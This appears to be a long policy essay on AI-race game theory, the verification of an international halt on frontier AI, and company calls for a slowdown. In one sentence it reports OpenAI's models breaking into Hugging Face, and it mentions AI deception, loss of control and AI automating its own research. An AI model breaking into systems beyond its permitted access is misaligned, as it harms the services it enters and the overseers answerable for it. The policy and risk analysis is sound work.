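|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race alone, both halt, both race, halt alone | Penalties or rewards that make cheating unattractive |
| Stag hunt, or trust game | Both halt, race alone, both race, halt alone | Enough confidence that the rival will halt too |
| Deadlock | Race alone, both race, both halt, halt alone | A change in what the states want or believe |

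In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer a mutual halt. In a stag hunt, both also prefer a mutual halt, but each does better by halting if the other halts and by racing if the other races. A mutual halt and a mutual race are therefore both stable. In a deadlock, both states prefer a mutual race to a mutual halt, so neither has a reason to agree to halt. One participant in a forum debate guessed that the US government is in a deadlock, that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock, and that their employees are split among all three games.

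The same two states can move through all three games as the risk rises. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assigns each state a payoff of zero if neither builds superintelligence. It assumes that if both build, they are equally likely to win, and only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing −0.5 and a catastrophe −9, and let *p* be the chance that the winner loses control. Racing alone is then worth (1 − *p*) − 9*p*, which is better than a mutual halt if *p* is below 10%. A mutual race is worth 0.25(1 − *p*) − 9*p*, which is better than a mutual halt if *p* is below about 2.7%. The game is therefore a deadlock below about 2.7%, a prisoner's dilemma between that and 10%, and a stag hunt above 10%.

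If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the stag hunt begins at a 1% risk of catastrophe. Ash's figure of 50% would be right only if a catastrophe were as bad as winning is good.

### A worked example

The following example is invented, not taken from a published model. Two equally capable states can each race or pause. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. In a catastrophe neither wins and both get −*C*, so *C* = 3 means that, compared with losing, a catastrophe is three times as bad as winning is good. Each state that races adds an independent 15% chance of catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, a state that races alone always wins, and two states that both race have even odds. They also have even odds if both pause, because the pause is temporary and one of them later builds superintelligence safely.

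| This state's choice | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.5 | −0.15*C* |
| Race | 0.85 − 0.15*C* | 0.36 − 0.28*C* |

If both race, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 0.85², or 72.25%. Each state wins in half of those cases, which gives the 0.36. The other 27.75% is the chance of a catastrophe, which gives the expected loss of 0.28*C*.

Suppose the rival pauses. Racing is better if

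0.85 − 0.15*C* > 0.5, so *C* < 0.35/0.15, or about 2.3.

Now suppose the rival races. Racing is better if

0.36125 − 0.2775*C* > −0.15*C*, so *C* < 0.36125/0.1275, or about 2.8.

If *C* is below 2.3, each state does best by racing whatever its rival does, and the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 2.3 and 2.8, each does best by matching the other, as in a stag hunt. Above 2.8, each does best by pausing whatever its rival does, so the states need neither a treaty nor trust to pause.

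If each racer adds a risk of *r* instead of 15%, the two boundaries become 1/(2*r*) − 1 and 1/(2*r*) − 1/2.

| Risk added by each racer | Racing is best regardless if *C* is below | Pausing is best regardless if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49 | 49.5 |
| 5% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 15% | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 1.2 |

So a high enough risk can make two selfish rivals stop, but only if stopping makes them safer. Suppose each state still adds a 10% risk after a pause, compared with 15% if it races. The boundaries then rise from 2.3 and 2.8 to 8 and 8.5. States in this example respond to how much risk a pause removes, so slow safety research makes a halt both less useful and harder to agree on.

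### If the rival's catastrophe kills everyone anyway

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the best case that even an enormous danger would not stop a race. It is usually wise to wait before making a risky investment that cannot be undone. But a state that waits still suffers if its rival's superintelligence escapes control. Because the state would suffer the harm of a catastrophe whether it waited or raced, that harm cancels out of its decision.

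This happens in the worked example if the total risk is 15% whether one state races or both do. Against a rival that races, racing is then worth 0.425 − 0.15*C* and pausing is worth −0.15*C*, so racing is better by 0.425 however large *C* is. The first version of the example instead assumes that a second racer adds to the danger. It would if either state's AI could escape, or if each state went faster because the other was close behind. It would add little if the two risks were not independent, as in the extreme case of the four-developer example.

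Even with a fixed 15% risk, the harm from a catastrophe cancels out of the comparison only if the rival is certain to race. If the rival might pause, a state that races could cause a catastrophe that would not otherwise happen. Pausing is better if the chance that the rival pauses is above 0.425/(0.15*C* + 0.075), which is 27% if *C* is 10 and about 3% if *C* is 100. A state that greatly fears a catastrophe therefore needs some trust in its rival, but very little, for pausing to be the better choice.

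Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also see the race as a trust game. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would defeat any army and that states care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions but argue that they make racing extremely dangerous. A rival might attack the project before it was finished, an AI able to defeat a superpower could also destroy the state that lost control of it, and whoever did control it could overthrow their own government. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if the chance that its rival will also hold back is more than one in nine. They therefore think verification could be enough even if it were far from perfect.

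They also show how a state that cares about survival could race anyway. Suppose the United States expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it expects a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control itself, whether or not China keeps control. Building is then the safer choice for the United States, despite a 10% risk of human extinction. But if it thought China's chance of building superintelligence was below 10%, it would do better to stop.

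### Four worlds

The states in the worked example are equally capable, but one may be ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for this in a model with four variables. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe.

- **Capability gap (Δ)** is how far the leading state is ahead, starting from zero.
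- **Winner's advantage (*W*)** runs from 0 to 1. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, so at *W* = 1 the winner takes everything.
- **Cost of uncontrolled AI (*C*)** is how bad a catastrophe is for both states, compared with the value of winning safely.
- **Technological uncertainty (σ)** is how loosely capability and speed determine who wins.

Each state chooses a safety level, *s*. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, so if it wins, it builds superintelligence without risk. A state that races has a level of 0.85, so if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. Racing makes a state more likely to win, because precautions slow development.

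These choices lead to four worlds. In **Safe Harmony**, the danger seems so great that both states pause. In **Preemption**, both race because each fears losing more than it fears a catastrophe. In **Trust**, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. In **Subversion**, the leading state pauses because it has a good chance of winning safely, while the trailing state races because cutting corners is its best chance to catch up.

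The appendix gives the costs at which each state changes its mind. Let ℓ be the chance that a state loses if both make the same choice, and let *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ, which measures how much racing helps. A state will match its rival's pause if

*C* ≥ *W*ℓ(1 − e^(−*B*))/(1 − *s*) − 1,

and will pause even while its rival races if

*C* ≥ *sW*ℓ(e^*B* − 1)/(1 − *s*) − 1.

The next table applies these formulas to the three settings that Roussel and colleagues plot. If both states made the same choice and the gap were 0.2, the leader would win 88% of the time in the first and third settings and 73% in the second.

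| Setting | No gap: both race if *C* is below | No gap: both pause if *C* is above | Gap of 0.2: both race if *C* is below | Gap of 0.2: both pause if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 2.2 |

Between the two costs, equal states are in Trust, while states with a gap of 0.2 are in Subversion.

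A smaller winner's advantage makes a pause easier, because losing is less disastrous. More uncertainty (σ) also makes a pause easier, because extra speed is then less likely to decide the race. σ is better understood as luck, because somebody always wins in Roussel and colleagues' formulas, although they describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

A capability gap makes the leader more willing to pause and the trailing state less willing. In the first setting, Trust disappears once the gap exceeds about 0.13. Yet a gap of 0.2 also lowers the cost at which both states pause from 8.9 to 3.6. At that cost, the leader pauses whatever the trailing state does, so the trailing state need not fear that the leader will race.

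*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the idea that the state that is behind in a race is harder to stop. People who were behind in a simulated race chose unsafe development more often than people who were ahead. They also tended to continue once both sides had chosen it, which suggests that a race is easier to prevent than to end. The evidence is limited because the players were not heads of government and their choices could not kill anyone.

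Trust covers a much wider range of costs here than the stag hunt did in the worked example. In Roussel and colleagues' first setting, a state that pauses while an equal rival races still wins 18% of the time, and only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. The risk is therefore 12.3% if one state races and 15% if both do. Because joining the race adds only 2.7 percentage points of risk, a state will pause alone only if the cost of a catastrophe is very high.

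### How much the states want to win

Roussel and colleagues build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the first formal model of an AI race. Several teams each have a random level of capability and choose a level of safety. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and whether its AI works or causes a disaster depends on how much safety the team gave up. A team's enmity measures how much it minds losing, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

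Suppose capability varies between teams by as much as safety can. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 67% if every team knows them all. If enmity falls to 0.5, these figures become 0% and 42%. With five teams and an enmity of 1, they are 80% and 83%. Information adds to the danger because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take fewer safety precautions.

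Armstrong and colleagues did not consider disasters much worse than losing to a hated rival. At an enmity of 1, a disaster is no worse for a team than losing the race. In the worked example, this corresponds to *C* = 0, at which both states always race. Roussel and colleagues find more room for a pause mainly because they allow for disasters much worse than losing.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that winning is worth less than racers think. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI at least as capable as the best humans at all mental work. A state that built it first might have too small a lead to dominate others, because its rivals could copy the technology, steal it or sabotage the project. If AI improved fast enough to make the lead large, the state would be more likely to lose control of the AI.

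They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because racing leaves less time for safety research, diplomacy and new laws. Then they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because winning may not bring dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

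This is true only by a narrow margin. If the rival is certain not to race, racing and not racing are both worth 3. If it might race, racing is better, because a mutual race is worth 1 and being the only one to hold back is worth 0. If racing alone were worth even slightly less than 3, this would be a trust game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of their numbers matters, and that extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, which would strengthen their case. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

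### Races that last for years

A real race gives states many chances to react to each other. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the research organisation RAND, study both a single choice and a series of choices. Developing AGI first is worth *A* and second is worth *B*. A careful state has a chance *x* of beating one that accelerates, and both pay a cost *c* if either accelerates. With a single choice, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma if

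(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

and in a trust game if *c* is larger. The left-hand side is what a state expects to gain by accelerating while its rival is careful. If *A* − *B* is 10 and *x* is 20%, the gain is 3, so a cost of 2 gives a prisoner's dilemma and a cost of 4 gives a trust game. Mutual acceleration remains stable at any cost, because one accelerating state is enough to incur all of it.

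When states choose repeatedly, what they earn before AGI arrives also matters. Suppose the gain is 3 and the cost is 2. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, both states can stay careful as long as this earns each of them at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, each needs to earn at least 1 more. Cooperation is therefore easier while AGI seems far away, but only if careful development benefits states more in the meantime. A state that expects faster development to bring in more money and military power straight away would expect to benefit more from accelerating.

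In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can speed up or slow down their AI development at any moment. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more capable company gets ahead of that research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. Each company's profits grow as its own capability increases and shrink as its rival's does.

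The result has the same pattern as the worked example. If the danger is low, only racing is stable. If it is moderate, the companies may either race or move no faster than safety research. If it is high, restraint is stable but continual racing no longer is. In one example, safety research moves at half the maximum speed of development, and the danger becomes moderate at a disaster rate of 0.5 and high at 1. If safety research moved at nine-tenths of the maximum speed, those thresholds would be 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research can therefore make restraint easier to sustain, because a company gains less by racing ahead of it.

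The companies in this model care only about their profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, restraint would be easier still. Restraint is harder when progress is hidden, because a company can build a lead before its rival notices.

### Why feasibility depends on perceived risk

In all these models, the risk of catastrophe determines how much there is to gain from a halt and also affects whether the rivals will agree to one. In the worked example with *C* = 4, both states race if they think each racer adds a risk below 10%, and both pause if they think it is above about 11%. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that adding existential risks to a race could create conditions for cooperation.

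If the risk really is 60%, there will probably be more accidents, more worrying test results and more alarmed experts than if it is 5%. Governments would see some of this evidence, so a halt would be more likely. People who compare strategies often treat the level of risk and the chance of a halt as separate, and give a halt the same chance, say 2%, at either level of risk. The break-even formula also has separate terms for them. If delay does no harm, a campaign for a halt needs about the same chance of success at either level, but it would be more likely to reach that chance if the risk is 60%.

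This works only to the extent that leaders notice the risk. A pessimist whose P(doom) is 90% cannot infer from that estimate that a halt is feasible, because the people who would have to agree to it may put the risk at 1%. And if AI looks safe until just before a catastrophe, the risk could be very high without making a halt any more feasible.

Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders' fear of losing control is growing. They cite open letters by researchers, new government safety institutes, and polls such as a 2023 survey in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. They conclude that a stable moratorium may be closer than people assume. Their evidence suggests that concern has spread, but it doesn't measure *C*. A leader can worry about extinction, set up a safety institute and still think that losing to a rival would be worse.

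### How far to trust the models

Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% risk themselves, based on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. But those researchers were estimating the danger from AI in general, not how much of it a state would avoid by pausing. Raising the risk from racing to 30% widens the range of costs for Trust in the first setting, with equal states, from 1.6–8.9 to about 0.6–21. States then agree to a mutual pause more readily but are much less willing to pause alone, because the formulas assume that a state which takes more risk also goes faster.

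A state also contains people and organisations with different preferences. Roussel and colleagues point out that a US government has to think about the next election, and the decisions that help it win may be bad for the country in the long run. An AI company may gain from a race that its country would be better off avoiding. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* suggested that leaders who expect superintelligence to cure ageing might want to build it for their own sake. As in Bostrom's model of the best launch date, such a leader could prefer a risky race to a long halt, which would make the game a deadlock. The post's author doubted that government leaders think about this yet, but thought the heads of AI companies might.

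The models mostly assume that both states know the payoffs and agree about the risk. Suppose *C* is 4 in the worked example, and one state thinks each racer adds a 15% risk while the other thinks each adds 5%. The first will pause and the second will race, whatever the other does, so convincing just one government of the danger can lead it to halt alone. In a stag hunt, even two governments that agree about the danger may race if neither knows what the other believes.

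Leaders may also be wrong about the danger. If each racer adds a 30% risk but both governments believe it adds only 5%, they will race at any *C* below 9, although pausing would be best for each of them at any *C* above 1.2. If governments instead overestimate the risk, they could keep a halt in place for years after it had stopped being useful.

A mistaken belief about the rival can also cause a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if a state races because it expects its rival to, it may give the rival a reason to start. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives the same warning about Washington, which it considers the only capital promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. In the worked example with *C* = 2.5, a state should pause only if it thinks the rival has at least a 63% chance of pausing. If two governments each put this chance at 50%, both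 would race, even if each would have paused had it known the other was willing.

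## Could a global halt be verified and enforced?

Two governments that would both prefer a halt may still race if neither can check what the other is doing. A halt therefore needs a way to check that parties comply (verification) and a way to stop any that cheat. Inspectors can look for the large number of chips used in training. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while running the finished model (inference) takes only a few.

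Three groups have published detailed plans that build on this difference. MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 would stop general-purpose AI from advancing, perhaps for decades. In October 2026 a group of academics proposed building a ten-year pause into the chips. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would let AI advance slowly under inspection and then pause it for five years.

### A limit on training

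*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft agreement. It would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ceiling is low, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

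The United States and China would lead the agreement. Their police and intelligence agencies would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Anyone whose chips had more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility, where inspectors would check that no one was using the chips to train banned models. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs around 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 would reach the lower threshold in a week but would need about two years to reach the ceiling.

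The draft also restricts research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview them and protect those who report violations. Approved training runs could use only methods from a fixed list, and a new method in an approved run would be evidence of banned research.

If a country openly refused to comply, the coalition would start with export controls and sanctions, and could then disrupt that country's AI project by other means. Scher and colleagues want every country to take part. They estimate that a US halt would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a US-China halt perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.

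### Chips that cannot train

More than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" in a working paper. Under their plan, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. These lack some of the operations that training needs, and manufacturers could also design them to run only approved models. Governments would register and monitor the old chips, then phase them out as the new ones arrived. Three of the researchers, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, conclude in a newspaper article about the paper, *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA de vanguardia*, that such a pause could last a decade or more.

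The plan relies on chokepoints in the chip supply chain. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and ASML gets the mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. High-purity quartz and refined rare earths also come from only a few places. *AI breakout time* points out that a $400 million purchase is much easier to trace than a $40,000 one, and that anyone building their own lithography machines would first need cutting-edge lasers and optics, which have their own supply chains.

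China has come closest to making everything at home. In an interview with Nautilus, the statistician William Fithian said China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components. He thinks other countries could slow down a superpower that openly refused to pause, but that forcing it to stop would be much harder. The plan therefore assumes that both the United States and China want to pause if each can check on the other.

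Anyone who secretly trained a frontier model during a halt would have to hide a very large operation. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months, at a site in Texas larger than Central Park. Anyone who repeated this in secret would have to pretend the chips were doing something else, such as serving paying customers. There would also be records of the chips, because manufacturers log them and businesses deduct them from their taxes. Fithian adds that China has less of this hardware than OpenAI does. The tools for checking what a chip is doing are still immature, but they only need to catch cheating on this scale.

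Chips that can run only one model already exist. The start-up Taalas has etched a small Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B, permanently into silicon, according to *Hardwired*. The company reports that the chip runs it 74 times as fast as Nvidia's H200. The model has eight billion parameters, so at the same density a model with a trillion would need about 125 chips. Few customers want such a chip because frontier models go out of date quickly, but a pause would remove that drawback.

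### A slowdown that can be undone

Plan A allows much more. In the scenario, as *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause AI at the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart in 2040. Before the pause, the deal forbids the very rapid progress that could follow if AI took over AI research.

Each country would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count the chips and audit the data centres. Companies could train models only in audited data centres and would have to publish their methods, while data centres that serve customers would stay private. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports the project's estimate that about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that countries could declare. The project also estimates that the first verification hardware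 would cost less than $10 billion, and that checks would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

If the world had ten million chips, the missing 1% would be 100,000, about as many as were used to train Astra. The project argues that a secret effort using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open projects. This is a good argument while the open projects are advancing, but in a halt, or during Plan A's own five-year pause, a secret project would only have to pass a fixed level of capability.

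Plan A also tries to make progress reversible. If a deal broke down, the world might by then have 10 or 100 times as much computing power as when the deal began, so a new race would be much faster. Each side would therefore either hold kill switches for the other's new chips or build its own new data centres in a third country, where its rival could destroy them without killing anyone. For example, the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada.

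Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* agrees that this is the right problem to worry about. But kill switches destroy only hardware. The paper points out that under Plan A, companies publish new algorithms and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use, so a country that left the deal could use all the banned ones almost immediately. Another critic of the AI Futures Project's plan complained that it covers in detail how each side could watch the other and destroy its chips, but barely covers how the parties would make decisions.

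Some checks could start without new hardware. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes putting US and Chinese inspectors inside AI companies to read internal messages, code and records of chip use. The inspectors could then enforce rules that nobody can check by counting chips, such as a ban on AI doing AI research by itself.

| | MIRI's draft | Hardwired pause | Plan A |
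|---|---|---|---|
| What it bans | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and research towards superintelligence | Making chips that can train, and eventually using the old ones | Very rapid progress, then any progress beyond top human experts |
| How inspectors catch cheats | Chip tracking, inspections and interviews with researchers | A chip register and controls on chip factories and their suppliers | Declared data centres, audits and published research |
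| How long it lasts | As long as necessary, possibly decades | About ten years, perhaps more | About a decade, including a five-year pause that could continue |
| What it assumes about algorithms | Governments can stop most of the progress | Progress is slow enough that secret training stays conspicuous | Governments can slow progress, so most gains come from extra chips |

### Smaller and smaller training runs

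All three plans get harder to enforce as developers learn to train models more efficiently. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a banned capability would need 1/243 of the original computing after five years. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²³, which is below MIRI's ceiling. Training a model like Astra would take about 410 chips instead of 100,000, and about two after ten years.

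Progress could also be faster. Barnett cites estimates of threefold to sixtyfold a year. Progress can come in jumps, too. Scher and colleagues quote an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at once.

A halt should slow algorithmic progress, however, because researchers test many of their ideas in large training runs. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A guessed that about 90% of this progress depends on scale. If that is right, and a halt ended all the progress that depends on scale, the rest would continue at a tenth of the old pace, and a threefold fall in the computing power needed for training would take ten years instead of one. The next table starts from 100,000 chips and treats all chips as equally powerful. The last column shows when the training run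 would fit on 16 chips, the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored facility under MIRI's draft.

| Pace of algorithmic progress | Chips needed after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixtyfold a year | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 | 2 |
| Threefold a year | 410 | 2 | Fewer than 1 | 8 |
| Half as fast as threefold | 6,400 | 410 | 2 | 16 |
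| A tenth as fast as threefold | 58,000 | 33,000 | 11,000 | 80 |

These figures extend a short historical trend a long way, and there must be some limit to how little computing a model can need. They also apply to a model like Astra. If dangerous AI takes ten times as much computing, it would take about two more years of the threefold trend to bring it down to 16 chips. A cheat might manage it sooner by training one model across many small clusters. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, but skilled cheats might hide the transfers.

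### Can governments stop the research?

Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think a long halt would require it, because otherwise inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Barnett thinks a halt of more than a few months would need some restrictions.

Restrictions on AI research would be much harder to verify than the number of chips. Inspectors can check the chips they know about, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that researchers could still improve algorithms in a secret data centre and use them there. Researchers might also move to a country that refuses inspections, and governments may be unwilling to open their classified programmes. Barnett's main reason for hope is that few people can advance frontier AI, so others might notice if a government recruited many of them.

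AI that does research would weaken that safeguard. Because inference needs so few chips, inspectors would have to scan what people ask models to do on nearly every cluster that could run one. The agents Chen and colleagues used already propose and test training methods, though on small models and for safety research.

One critic of Plan A expected researchers to find an algorithm so efficient that superintelligence could run on modest hardware, and wanted governments to ban the sharing of new ideas. A supporter replied that the US and Chinese governments would then both have the algorithm, and each could secretly run it. One of the scenario's writers was open to tighter rules if they had enough political support, but feared that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the danger. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a defender answers that sudden breakthroughs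 that need far less computing than frontier systems have been rare. That record is reassuring over a period of five years, but much less so over forty.

One contributor to Plan A preferred to restrict the supply of chips heavily and let work on algorithms continue, expecting the shortage to slow that work. The contributor thought this alone might gain 15 to 30 years. This would avoid policing ideas, but it relies on a guess about how strongly algorithmic progress depends on large experiments.

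### What existing models could still do

A model can become more capable without more training. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP can perform at frontier level if it reasons for longer, tries many answers or works with other software. The hardwired pause would make this cheaper, since its chips are built for inference. An approved model with a thousand times more computing power might be able to do things its safety tests never covered. Barnett answers that dangerous amounts of inference may need large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. The inspectors would then have to limit how people use approved models as well as which models people run.

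Containing a dangerous model after someone had trained it would be even harder. The largest open models are only about a terabyte, so a country could not prove that it had deleted every copy. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains such a model, including one that could automate AI research. He thinks governments would struggle to reverse the spread of chips, and could hardly ever reverse algorithmic progress or the creation of a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues thought their plan would have been technically sufficient in late 2025, but warned that further advances could weaken it.

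### Less time to respond

Catching a cheat is useful only if the other side still has time to respond. Gan models this for a pause in which computing power keeps doubling every six months and the leading country starts six months ahead. If the follower cheats at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader's halted program. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because it has more computing power to close the same gap. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a cheat would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

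Gan then works out when both countries would pay for enough monitoring. In his invented example, a country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other side finds out too late. A cheat that is caught in time gets 1, because the other country starts racing again. Let *w* be the number of months available to respond and *m* the monthly rate at which inspectors would discover cheating. They miss it for the whole period with probability e^(−*mw*), so cheating does not pay if

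1 + 2.2e^(−*mw*) ≤ 2.5, or *mw* ≥ 0.383.

Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*. A country gains only 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so it will not accept an *m* above about 0.056. The time to respond must therefore be at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that after 18.9 months of pause, so the agreement could last no longer. If monitoring reduced payoffs by twice as much, the countries would never agree. If it reduced them by half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, which is still shorter than Plan A's 60-month pause.

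Gan did not estimate these payoffs from evidence, so the dates matter less than the direction of change. The hardwired pause would stop the production of training chips and so remove the main cause of the shrinking response time in his model, although better algorithms could still shorten it. Plan A's kill switches would also help if the other side could use them before the cheating side finished.

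At the start of Gan's pause, the least monitoring that makes cheating unprofitable catches only about a third of attempts in time. That may be enough to deter a government that calculates as the model assumes, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Cutting that to one in ten would take six times as much monitoring, more than the countries would pay for in this example. Someone who thinks a single secret project could kill everyone would want the stricter standard.

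### Years or decades

*Is a pause enforceable* suggests that any policy of this kind may fail once a training run is too small to police. If efficiency keeps improving threefold a year, a run like Astra's would fall below MIRI's 16-chip limit after about eight years. Bostrom's basic model, with a 50% risk and steady safety research, gives a similar wait of 9.5 years. To last 9.5 years, a halt would need to slow algorithmic progress only slightly. To last 40 years, it would need to cut progress to about a fifth of its past pace.

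Governments have guarded nuclear weapon designs for more than 40 years. But someone who steals a bomb design still needs enriched uranium, whereas a sufficiently efficient training algorithm would run on chips that people already own. The evidence that governments could enforce a halt for some years is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they could enforce one for decades.

Feasibility then depends on how long the halt needs to last. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a campaign has a 10% chance of getting governments to sign an agreement, and that a signed agreement has a 70% chance of holding for eight years but only a 15% chance of holding for 40. The campaign then has a 7% chance of producing a long enough halt if safety research needs eight years, but only a 1.5% chance if it needs 40. The break-even chance in the earlier high-risk example was about 6.2%, so someone who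 thinks the research needs eight years should campaign for the halt, while someone who thinks it needs 40 should do safety research, even though both put the risk at 60%.

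## Will governments agree, and can advocates change the odds?

The last example used an invented 10% chance that a campaign gets governments to sign. Nobody can measure the real chance, but company leaders and governments made many relevant statements in 2026, and one well-known forecaster revised his estimate soon after publishing it.

### What the AI companies asked for

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes how much of the work of building Claude the company had handed over to Claude. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. Anthropic concluded that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It also said that a credible pause needs rules on what starts it, what ends it and who decides,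 but it did not propose any.

In *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention*, Hahn, who teaches information systems at the National University of Singapore, criticised that omission and asked what safety research would have to achieve before development could resume. The question is fair, but Hahn also says Anthropic called for a worldwide pause, when it had asked only for the option of one. Both Hahn and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) note that Anthropic had filed to go public only days earlier.

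The next appeal came from employees, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. More than 1,200 people at the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic also endorsed the statement as a company, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, in case the world ever needs them. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that they don't want a pause. Some wanted more than this. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming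 acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and called for coordination to slow it, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

On 12 September, Amodei called for a slowdown now. In 2023 he had thought slowing down made little sense, because the models of the time could not do much deceiving or hacking on their own. According to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026), he now thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could substantially reduce the risk, if developers spend it on making their models safe. Altman agreed and promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis supported the general direction. All this took nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

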